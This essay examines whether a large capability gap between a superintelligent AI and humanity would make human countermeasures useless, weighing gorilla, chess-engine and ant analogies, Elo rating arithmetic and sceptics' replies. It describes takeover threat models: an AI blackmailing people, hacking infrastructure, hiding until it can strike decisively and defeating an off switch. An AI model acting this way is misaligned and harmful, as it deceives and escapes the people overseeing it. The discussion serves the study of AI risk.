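# Gorillas, chess engines and AI: whether a large capability gap makes adaptation useless

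## The two analogies and the terms they use

The weaker side in a conflict can usually watch what the stronger side does and find ways to counter some of it. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how much stronger one side must become before nothing its opponent learns makes a difference. Much of the argument relies on comparisons with gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans decide, and with human chess players, who lose to modern chess programs however they prepare. People who expect a sufficiently advanced AI to overpower humanity use both comparisons. Sceptics answer that both depend on conditions that might not hold in a conflict between humans and an AI.

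The capability gap between two sides is the difference in how well they can achieve their aims against resistance. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever other parties want or do. Taken literally, his definition describes the extreme case of complete power, in which nothing the other side does or has learned affects the result.

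Adaptation is a change in one side's behaviour, tools or makeup that reduces the effect of what the other side does. For example, British bombers attacking Hamburg in July 1943 dropped foil-covered paper strips, which filled German radar screens with false echoes. Within weeks, many German pilots had switched to hunting by eye over the target, where fires and searchlights lit up the bombers. By early 1944, night-fighter crews had a new radar that used a longer wavelength, which the strips did not disturb. That summer, a German night fighter landed in England by mistake, British engineers examined its radar, and bomber crews began dropping longer strips. Each counter worked for a while. Both sides had engineers and factories, and both had a response time short enough to matter before the war ended. Response time is how long a side needs to notice a threat, find an answer and put it into use.

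### Gorillas and chess engines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the gorilla comparison its best-known form. According to the Oxford Martin School's page for his book *Superintelligence* (2014), other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their dominant position to their cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas therefore "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves". Bostrom expects the fate of humans to depend in the same way on a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

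A gorilla can learn to avoid a path where it has met hunters, but it cannot learn what a logging concession is or who draws the boundary of a national park, and these matter more to its group's survival. Bostrom's sentence is more about dependence than fighting. Humans mostly cleared the forest for their own reasons, and other humans set up the reserves. People use the analogy to show that the human future could depend on what an AI did even if the AI did not hate anyone or treat humanity as an opponent. Bostrom also saw a difference between the two cases, which is that humans get to make the first move because they will build the machine, whereas gorillas had no say in the design of humans.

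Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the problem of humans having to keep power, permanently, over entities more powerful than themselves. He argues that humans will face this problem because their intelligence gives them power over other species and they will build systems with superhuman intelligence. He traces the worry to Alan Turing, who said in a 1951 lecture that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

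The chess comparison is about a direct contest against an opponent playing to win. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue program in 1997, and programs have improved enormously since. Stockfish's developers describe their free chess engine as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. Chess players are good at adapting. They study an opponent's past games, prepare openings and steer towards positions that suit them. This helps them beat other people, but they still lose to a modern engine on equal terms.

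MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay by a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, explains why preparation helps so little. The chess engine Stockfish has a fixed goal but no fixed plan. If an opponent blocks one line of attack, it calculates again from the new position and finds another, so both sides adapt, but the engine adapts better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss prediction on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Nobody can predict Stockfish's moves without playing at least as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will win. Knowing the rules perfectly does not help, because they have far more consequences than a human mind can work out. When a stronger player makes a surprising move, the move most likely reveals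 one of those consequences.

In the chess analogy, Stockfish stands for a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and humans would reject. Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, and MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to remove human obstacles because doing so would help it achieve its goals. MIRI quotes Russell asking his audience to picture the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines make better moves than people do. If the analogy holds, human countermeasures would help about as little as a grandmaster's home preparation helps against Stockfish.

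### Kinds of gap

The gorilla and chess engine analogies involve different advantages, a difference that is easy to miss when both are called "intelligence". A capability gap can be in skill, knowledge, speed, numbers or equipment.

Skill is how well a side chooses with what it has. Chess nearly isolates skill because both players see the whole board and start with the same sixteen pieces. One side can be far more skilled without playing perfectly. The LessWrong essay *Generalisation isn’t actually that important* presents a blocked position in which White's extra pieces are useless. A person quickly sees that the game is a draw, but the chess engine Stockfish rates White as winning until its search comes within reach of the fifty-move rule, under which a game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

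Knowledge is what a side has found out, and a side can gain it without becoming more intelligent. For example, British engineers learned which wavelength to jam by examining the captured radar.

Speed is how much thinking or acting a side fits into a given time. It also contributes to the engine's skill. On the best hardware, Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second. Speed is central to MIRI's picture of superintelligence. Its lower bound is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which comes to nearly two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up by the same factor, just as a car that goes a hundred times faster does not get the shopping done a hundred times sooner. It expects fast thinkers to avoid much of the delay by planning and simulating more and testing less,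 as designers of space probes do.

"Numbers" means how many individuals or copies of a program a side can put to work. Humans outnumber gorillas by thousands to one, and the owner of a trained AI can run as many copies as the available computers allow.

Equipment covers tools, weapons and materials. MIRI compares a superintelligence fighting humanity to a twenty-first-century army fighting an eleventh-century one. The modern soldiers were born no cleverer, but they inherited nine centuries of other people's inventions, so their advantage in equipment began as an advantage in knowledge. Much of MIRI's case depends on one advantage leading to another in this way, above all on speed of thought leading to new technology.

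Humans are ahead of gorillas in skill, speed, stored knowledge, numbers and equipment. A chess engine is ahead of a human player in skill, speed and stored knowledge of chess, but the rules keep numbers and equipment equal. We therefore cannot learn from the gorilla case which of the five advantages explains the outcome, or from the chess case what happens when the less skilled side has more of something else.

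Russell himself warns against putting AI systems on a single scale of intelligence. He points out that a search engine has a very good memory but cannot plan at all, while a chess program is the other way round.

The warning still applies in December 2026, when AI is far ahead of people in some fields and oddly unreliable in others. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it working with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Humanity’s First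 Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released on 24 November, tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Across all 18 models, most of the wrong answers involved reading pictures. Systems with these strengths and weaknesses are not yet superintelligent in the sense used here.

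### Closed and open contests

Chess is a closed contest, meaning that its rules, resources and legal moves are fixed. A losing player cannot bring in extra pieces, ask a friend for advice or move the game to another board. In an open contest, the sides can add resources, recruit allies, change the rules or refuse to play. Wars, epidemics and most business rivalries are open contests. The relation between humans and gorillas is also open, but only humans have been able to make much use of these options.

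Russell similarly distinguishes the simulated Go board, which he calls an artificially defined environment, from the real world. His concern is with goals. Programmers can state exactly what counts as winning at Go, but they have very little chance of stating completely and correctly what they want a machine to do in the real world.

MIRI and the sceptics both accept that the world is more open than a chessboard. MIRI argues that this openness makes the weaker side's position worse, because a superintelligence could choose among far more lines of attack than humans could ever list and guard against. The sceptics reply that openness also gives the weaker side options that no chess player has.

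### Measuring a gap in chess

Closed contests have one great convenience, which is that people can measure the gap. Chess federations do it with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives the score to expect when the two players meet. Orr, in *Basic Rating Formulae* (2012), sets out the version that the Irish Chess Union uses. For a player rated d points lower than the opponent,

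expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

The term 10^(d/400) is the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's, so each additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies that ratio by ten. After an event, the federation adjusts a player's rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted scores. In Orr's example, a player rated 2000 beats another player rated 2000 and draws with one rated 2200. The formula predicts 0.5 points from the first game and 0.24 from the second. The player scores 1.5, so at the example's rate of adjustment the new rating is 2030.

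A player rated 700 points below the opponent has an expected score of about 1.7%. Dividing 700 by 400 gives 1.75, and 10 to the power 1.75 is about 56.2, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 56.2), or 1/57.2.

That figure is an expected score, not a probability of winning. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing, so 1.7% means about 17.5 points from a thousand games. The weaker player could get them from 35 draws and no wins, or from 17 wins and one draw, and the formula does not distinguish between the two records. The difference matters a good deal for questions about conflict, because holding a stronger opponent to a draw is not the same achievement as beating it.

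The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), works from a printed table in its rating regulations instead of the formula. An older edition of its handbook, in a chapter headed *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to the table. The two drift apart somewhat as the gap grows:

| Rating deficit | Expected score, formula | Expected score, FIDE table |
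|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 24% | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 8% |
| 700 | 1.7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0% |

A player rated 500 or 600 points above an opponent would probably still give up at least one draw in ten or twenty games, according to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*. Successive versions of a top engine are much closer in rating. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18. With a 44-point gap, the older version's expected score under the Elo formula is still about 44% of the points.

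Rating differences are less reliable when they are very large. For players rated below 2650, FIDE treats any difference above 400 points as 400 when it calculates rating changes, so official ratings make little use of the curve beyond that point. The formula never gives an expected score of zero, but FIDE's table shows zero for any deficit above 735 points. If one player loses every game, the results cannot determine the size of the gap. FIDE's regulations call the rating difference for a score of zero indeterminate and enter a notional 800 points. Ten straight losses to an engine are good evidence of a large gap, but they would be unsurprising whether the gap were 800 points or 2,000.

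## The argument that a large enough gap makes adaptation useless

Anyone who plays Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing how much stronger it is. People who expect a misaligned superintelligence to defeat humanity think conflicts in general work like this. They expect humans to adapt to a hostile AI, perhaps with great ingenuity, and to lose anyway, because once the capability gap is large enough, adaptation no longer affects the result.

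### Gorillas, chimpanzees and chickens

The gorilla comparison depends on how humans got so far ahead. Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with the human ability to think in abstractions, share complicated thoughts and build up information over generations. These abilities led to better tools, and farming later allowed denser populations, where ideas spread more easily and some people could specialise. Much of the gap therefore comes from cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves. Human brains have changed little in the past 50,000 years, but gorillas had far less to fear from people then than they do now. Gorillas did not keep up, because little of what one gorilla learns about humans reaches the next generation.

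Russell defended this kind of comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019) and adapted a chapter of the book as an article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He responds there to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, among others. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, and notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. One side can therefore lose control of its future to an opponent that is worse at some things. Russell's reply works against Kelly's argument, but leaves open which abilities would decide a conflict between humans and an AI.

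Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, uses chickens as his example. He told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in June 2025 that anyone who wants to know what life is like when "you're not the apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken", according to Metacast's transcript of *Godfather of AI*. People decide where chickens live, what they eat and when they die, and nothing a chicken learns affects any of this. People also keep billions of chickens, so the remark is about losing control and does not imply extinction. In another interview, quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton asked how many cases there are of something much less intelligent controlling something much more intelligent, and the interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, answered "Zero."

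Hinton himself has suggested a happier model, in which he would like superintelligent AIs to be the mothers and humans to be the babies (Fortune, 2025). The baby is as outmatched as the chicken, and it does well only because of what its mother wants. By October 2026 Hinton had also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, and was telling the *Guardian* that humans were creating "alien beings" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Calling for containment makes sense only if people can still act before the gap opens, which is the advantage Bostrom had in mind when he wrote that humans make the first move.

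### Predicting the win without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to the chess engine Stockfish. They titled the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "We'd Lose". Their website's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists questions they answer in the chapter, including how an AI could win a fight and how it could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer.

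AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) outlines the book's account of how an AI could gain power. An AI could start by paying or blackmailing people to act for it, later break into the systems that run infrastructure, and eventually control robots. The book's example of an AI obtaining money is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. After it posted an appeal for money to rent a server, it ended up with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from its followers. This shows that an AI can obtain money, but because the donors gave willingly, it is weak evidence that an AI could outwit people who were resisting.

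Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer any such sequence as a forecast. They distinguish "hard calls", such as which strategy an AI would use, from "easy calls", such as who would win. A win for Stockfish is also an easy call, but confidence in it comes mostly from a long record of games against strong opponents. No superintelligence has such a record, so the call that it would win relies on the general principle that a system better at steering events will reach its goal despite more kinds of obstacles.

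Go offers some evidence that such a lead can appear suddenly. According to MIRI, programs took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without human games, started with no knowledge of Go and surpassed every human player in three days. Human professionals had no time to adjust while the gap was still small. But the programs' lead gave them no power over anything outside Go.

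### Mr Humman offers his help

Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) attacks the common inference that, because every strong player has weaknesses, a weaker player must have something to contribute or exploit. Mr Humman, an amateur, gives himself a 40% chance against Mr Assi, an International Master. Another character, Tessa, tells him that he would need a rating of 2330 to have that chance against a player rated 2400. This matches the Elo formula, in which a 70-point deficit gives an expected score of 40%. A club player rated 1600 would have an expected score of 1% against the same opponent.

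Humman loses, and doesn't realise he is losing until near the end. He then proposes that he and Assi play as a team, so that each can "shore up" the other's weaknesses. Assi politely declines. He accepts that no two players have the same strengths and weaknesses, but he doesn't think this means Humman's strengths would cover his own weaknesses.

Tessa explains why by imagining a map with an arrow for every possible chess position, showing which of two players would probably make the better move and by how much. If nine in ten arrows favour the stronger player, a single rating difference will still predict the results very well, even though the others favour the weaker player. She also allows that Assi has weaknesses, which other International Masters might find and exploit. Humman could not detect them, and even his best play might not be good enough to take advantage of them. Adapting to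 a weakness therefore helps only an opponent who can find it and is strong enough at that point to exploit it.

Humman also appeals to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that a country can gain by trading with one that is worse at producing everything. In Tessa's example, one country needs an hour to make a sausage and two hours to make a bun, while a richer one needs two minutes for a sausage and one minute for a bun. If the rich country trades its buns for the poor country's sausages one for one, it gets each sausage for one minute's work instead of two, and the poor country gets each bun for one hour's work instead of two. The gain disappears if shipping costs too much or if the buyer has to check every sausage for rot. Assi would need longer to explain a chess problem to Humman than to solve it, and would then have to check Humman's answer. MIRI adds that the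 stronger side will stop trading if it gains more by overpowering or replacing its partner, as people did when they replaced horses with cars.

Assi limits his claim to chess. He is sure that Humman knows many things he does not, but chess is a much smaller universe than the Earth, and in it one player can simply be better. To apply the lesson to superintelligence, Tessa must also assume that an AI could be ahead of humanity across something as wide as the Earth. She supports this assumption with physical comparisons. The width of a woman's hips limits the size of a human brain, which runs on about twenty watts, while an AI could fill a large building and draw on nuclear power.

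Humman is an easy opponent for Tessa because he denies that anyone could be smarter than he is. One reader complained in the comments that he seems like a caricature. Another replied that people at Google DeepMind seriously use comparative advantage as a reason to expect that AI will turn out fine. A sceptic can accept everything Tessa says about Assi and still doubt that the gap between AI and humanity will become as wide as the one between Assi and Humman.

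### Ants and anteater farms

Ants are a more extreme comparison than gorillas. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that an AI as far above humans as humans are above ants could develop technologies that people now have trouble imagining, and would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. This reminded the host of people with guns meeting people with swords. That gap is much smaller, like the one between the Spanish and the Aztec and Inca empires.

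Nobody can give an example of an option they cannot imagine. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gets round this by making humans the stronger side, in a series of imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one of them, the humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals right beside ant colonies and kill them there. Sometimes an anteater eats a large number of ants first. The ants would have been better off without human help. They can encounter the anteaters but cannot understand why there are so many, because they have no concept of a farm and nobody could explain it to them.

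Conitzer contrasts this with a well-known story in the field, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips. People can see at once what went wrong in that story. He suspects a real superintelligence would do something people could not work out even afterwards, so they might never know "what hit us".

In another memoir, the humans are allowed to give the ants only information. They tell the ants where predators are, but some ants still get eaten because knowing a predator's location does not always let them avoid it. The humans cannot explain infectious disease to the ants, and a fungus wipes out many colonies. The weaker side can therefore fail even with a loyal informant, either because it cannot understand the warning or because it cannot act on it.

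Conitzer asks whether a weaker species could give a stronger one sensible instructions, and the humans in his memoirs are trying to serve the ants. His point also applies to conflict, because an enemy has an extra reason to hide its plans. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited, since humans and ants both evolved, whereas people would be building the AI. He also suggests that many researchers who hope to align superintelligent AI may be imagining systems less far above humans than humans are above ants.

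The comparison would fail if humans had crossed a threshold beyond which a mind can understand anything, given enough time. Humman claims this in Yudkowsky's story, having read in science fiction that a mind able to simulate every possible process is already as smart as a mind can be. Tessa answers that the same reasoning would make a vacuum-tube computer from 1945 as intelligent as a person. An immortal human could work through the arithmetic of a huge language model with pen and paper and still not understand what the model was reasoning about.

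Her answer rebuts the idea that nothing could be smarter than a human, but it does not show that humans would be as helpless as ants. People can notice effects they cannot explain, write them down and try remedies. James Lind, a naval surgeon, found in 1747 that citrus fruit cured scurvy, almost two centuries before chemists isolated vitamin C. No ant colony could do the same against the fungus. But Lind's patients stayed sick long enough for him to compare treatments, and he faced no opponent trying to mislead him.

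### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, these comparisons support an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers build a superintelligence that is far ahead of humanity at planning and inventing, and also at predicting what people will do.
2. The superintelligence is misaligned, and taking control away from humans would help it achieve its goals.
3. The world offers many ways of taking control, and a side that is far ahead can find ways that its opponent has not thought of.
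4. A human countermeasure can change the outcome only if people recognise the threat, have an answer ready in time, survive any early failures and choose an answer that the AI has not already prepared for.
5. If the gap is large enough, nearly every countermeasure fails at least one of these conditions.
6. Humanity therefore loses, although nobody can say beforehand how.

People who work on alignment mostly hope to make premise 2 false. For example, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about their true objective and therefore defer to people. The gorilla and chess comparisons are mainly meant to support premises 3 and 5.

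Premise 3 is somewhat stronger if an AI can make many attempts. MIRI expects a superintelligence to prepare many takeover attempts at once if it has to, and only one would need to work. Suppose there were ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But real attempts would not be independent. One countermeasure, such as cutting power to the AI's data centres, could stop several at once, and a failed attempt would alert people to the rest. MIRI's reply is in effect premise 5, since it expects the AI to hide until it can strike decisively.

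The argument can apply to a gradual loss of control as well as a sudden attack. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes rapid destruction from a gradual process in which AI systems gain power and resources until humans no longer control the future. Gorillas lost control gradually. A gradual loss would give people more time to respond, but it might not be clear when they should start.

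### Four ways adaptation can fail

Premise 5 combines four different failures, and no single analogy supports all of them.

The weaker side may not understand the threat. The examples of gorillas, chickens and ants all support this possibility, and Conitzer's anteater farm illustrates it best. Chess supports it less well, because a human player knows all the rules, sees every move and knows that the engine is trying to give checkmate. Humman does not see what Assi's moves are leading to, but he knows he is in a game. The victims at the end of Yudkowsky's story do not know even that. While Humman is explaining to Tessa how much he has to offer machine minds, two mosquito-sized flying robots land on their necks and kill them both within seconds.

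Adaptation may also come too late, even if people understand the threat perfectly. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with horses. Somebody could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but nobody could have done it with the technology of 1908, when the Model T came out, even with a head start of two to twenty years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect attempts to upgrade human brains to lose to AI in the same way. This kind of failure does not require an enemy, since car makers were not trying to outwit horses.

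Exponential growth makes delays more dangerous. MIRI worries about self-replicating machines or microorganisms that could spread from undetectable to ubiquitous in a few doublings. One gram of something that doubles every day weighs about a kilogram after ten days and about a tonne after twenty. Anyone who needs two weeks to respond has to start while there is almost nothing to see. Chess cannot illustrate this, because the engine has to wait for its opponent to move. Humman takes as long as he likes over his moves and still loses to Assi, who answers at once, so his defeat is evidence about skill but little evidence about speed.

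People may not get a second chance to adapt to a much more capable AI. Developers now make AI systems behave by letting them fail and correcting them, many times over. MIRI argues that this method stops working once a single failure could kill everyone. It also doubts that weaker systems provide useful practice, since a system with no real chance of taking over has good reason to behave until it gets one. The species that humans have wiped out support this possibility, since they could not adapt afterward. In chess, by contrast, people have had decades of rematches against engines and still lose, which suggests that repeated practice would not always close a large gap. However, a decisive first strike does not require a large gap. An assassin can be less capable than the victim in almost every respect. If the danger from AI lies mainly in having only one chance, it could arise well before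 AI surpasses humans by as much as humans surpass gorillas.

Finally, the stronger side may foresee how the weaker side will respond. Chess and Go support this better than any animal comparison does. An engine examines its opponent's possible replies before it moves, so it has usually already considered the opponent's best one. People clearing a forest, by contrast, never needed to work out how the gorillas would respond.

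Russell applies the point to the suggestion that people could simply switch a dangerous AI off. Alan Turing had already considered turning off the power "at strategic moments", though without much faith in the idea. Russell argues that a superintelligence would have thought of the off switch and taken steps against it, because a machine that is switched off cannot achieve its objective. He says people could no more switch it off than beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". His comparison assumes that the AI can stop people from using the switch, as well as predict that they will try. In chess, a player can foresee a move and still be unable to counter it. For example, an engine that starts without its queen still foresees its opponent's replies, but a competent human player can beat it.

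## The reply that the analogies assume a huge gap, a closed contest and an unequipped opponent

The engine without its queen loses because the two sides no longer start equal. Sceptics think the gorilla and chess comparisons depend on similar conditions that are easy to overlook: that AI will be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of gorillas, that a conflict would resemble a game with fixed rules and equal armies, and that people would fight it with only their own brains. Few sceptics deny that AI will surpass humans at many tasks, but they doubt that this would make human countermeasures useless.

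### Whether the gap between humans and apes can open again

Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), traces human power over chimpanzees to symbolic language and to technology that each generation improves, both of which chimpanzees lack entirely. Gaining them was a step from zero to one, which Vinding argues nobody can take twice. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could only refine the predictions. Biologists have already worked out how species evolve, so a superintelligence could only add detail.

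Vinding attributes most of the gap to cumulative culture, since early humans probably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people do now but had nobody to teach them. If human power comes mainly from culture, a better "brain" should give a single machine much less power than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests.

The economist Robin Hanson uses similar reasoning against the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. In a passage that Vinding quotes, he argues that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot understand anything abstractly, whereas humans can and have sciences of mind to help them. Hanson (1998) had already made this argument about ants in *Incomprehensible Minds*. It is a fair answer to Conitzer's story of the ants and the anteater farm, because people have the concepts of a farm, a feint and a front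 company, and can form new ones.

But understanding an opponent in general terms might not help much. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that taught itself chess, rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can follow most of its moves. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this as evidence that superintelligence would look more familiar than alien. Its author would still bet their life savings that AlphaZero could win a hundred games before the world's grandmasters, working together, won one.

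A technology can also be incomprehensible to people when no step from zero to one separates them from its makers. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines showing an air conditioner's design to someone in 1517. That person had language, books and a modern brain, but would not have recognised the design as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. Unlike a gorilla, that person could learn the physics afterwards, but in a conflict this would help only people who survived their first encounter with the technology.

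Vinding's history also does not explain why humans accumulate culture and chimpanzees do not. A chimpanzee that grows up in a house full of books does not learn to read. The AI researcher François Chollet argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation and that individual brains are not what limits it. MIRI replies that anyone who argues against greatly superhuman intelligence has to explain why the same argument would not also rule out humans getting so far ahead of chimpanzees.

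The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that brains and culture drove each other. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of food processing. Once people had learned it, they could manage with smaller stomachs and feed bigger brains, which could then sustain more culture. If Henrich is right, culture was partly a product of better brains, so Vinding cannot treat the two as alternative explanations. But a better brain would not necessarily start the same kind of process again.

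The post itself finds no general pattern of smarter animals dominating less intelligent ones. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them. Katja Grace, who wrote the list of counterarguments that AI Impacts published in 2022, similarly remarks that elephants have not defeated gnats. The animal evidence therefore seems to show a threshold that only humans have crossed, rather than a steady increase in dominance with intelligence.

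Nobody knows whether there is another threshold above the human one. One commenter on the LessWrong post thinks there cannot be, because a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, which leaves only differences in speed. Another answers that speed might be enough, because someone who woke up for one day a month while everyone else lived normally would feel overwhelmed after a few of those days.

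### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against treating the gap as a single quantity, as all of the above does. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. One formula might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different figure. They conclude that nobody can rank all minds on one scale without throwing away most of the information.

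Their term "strange intelligence" describes a mind whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from a human's. They expect AI systems to be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others, and sometimes to combine superhuman insight with surprising errors in the same field. Image classifiers, for example, recognise objects under a huge range of conditions, but someone who knows how can make a classifier mistake a picture for something else by altering it in ways no human would notice.

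This gives sceptics some comfort, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably stay ahead of AI at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. But they warn against treating a system's bizarre failures as proof that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody thinks this makes them stupid. A system that misreads a simple drawing might still be excellent at breaking into computers. Its weaknesses would matter in a conflict only if its opponents could make the outcome depend on them. The differences between AI and people could also put people at a disadvantage, because the less a mind resembles ours, the easier it is to miss what it is doing.

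### Planning in an unpredictable world

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the journalist Timothy Lee objects to the book's chess comparisons (*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI, 2025). Chess players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead. Generals know much less about the enemy, and battles rarely go as planned. He adds that chess players start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

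Lee also uses one of the book's own arguments against it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of natural selection, and that AI training is unpredictable in the same way. Lee agrees and thinks the same is true of living cells, wars and elections. He therefore doubts their guess that a superintelligence could work out the secrets of DNA within a week and then design new forms of life. He thinks it would have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

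According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to deal with such delays by getting more out of existing data, using its first experiments to build faster laboratories, and over-engineering its technology so that it works despite any remaining uncertainty. Human engineers routinely over-engineer too. A bridge designer does not know which lorries will cross the bridge, so makes it strong enough for much heavier ones than it is likely to carry. Over-engineering is less reliable against people, because they can search for conditions that the technology cannot withstand.

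The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make the most careful version of the argument from unpredictability in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They sketch how much ability a good prediction requires at different distances into the future. At short range, the required ability rises with distance, because there is more to know and work out. Beyond some horizon, the system becomes unpredictable, and the cleverest forecaster does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb. For example, weather models give a great advantage over the next few days, but for a date several months away it is hard to improve on the seasonal average.

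A little arithmetic shows why extra ability brings diminishing returns. In a chaotic system, small errors about the present grow into large errors about the future. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. The time gained by measuring the present more accurately is then

extra days = 2 × log₂(factor by which the initial error shrinks)

A forecaster with measurements a thousand times more accurate can predict about 20 days further ahead, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings and each doubling adds about two days. Gaining another 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement.

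Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company can test a ten-year strategy only by following it for ten years. They accept that an AI might be able to make such long-term plans, but they don't expect it to be much better at this than people.

### What the Swedish scores show

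To support this, Barak and Edelman use the scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had compared across occupations. Some of the figures are:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
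| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the chief executives of large firms but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman take these tests to measure the ability to process information, and infer that this ability matters less for long-range decisions than for a doctor's or lawyer's work. If it were the key to leadership, they would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

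These averages are weak evidence of how much intelligence helps people in these jobs, because they partly reflect how people get the jobs. Medical schools select students largely by academic results, while someone can take over a family firm without passing an exam. Barak and Edelman answer that firms paying such high salaries would already be hiring more intelligent chief executives if that were worthwhile.

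Chief executives' scores rise steadily with the size of the firm, which is evidence against Barak and Edelman's argument. They count the number of people a decision involves as part of its horizon, so test scores should matter less at the top of a large firm than at the top of a small one. Their benchmark of three standard deviations is also impossible to reach. The army's scale runs from 1 to 9 with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a perfect score is only two standard deviations above the mean. Still, the chief executives' 6.7 is well short of 9, and firms clearly look for something besides a high score.

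A more basic problem is that all these men have human brains. MIRI argues that differences among people cannot show the limits of what intelligence can do, because Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than anyone else's. AlphaGo Zero worked out Go alone and then beat the best players, which no human could have done.

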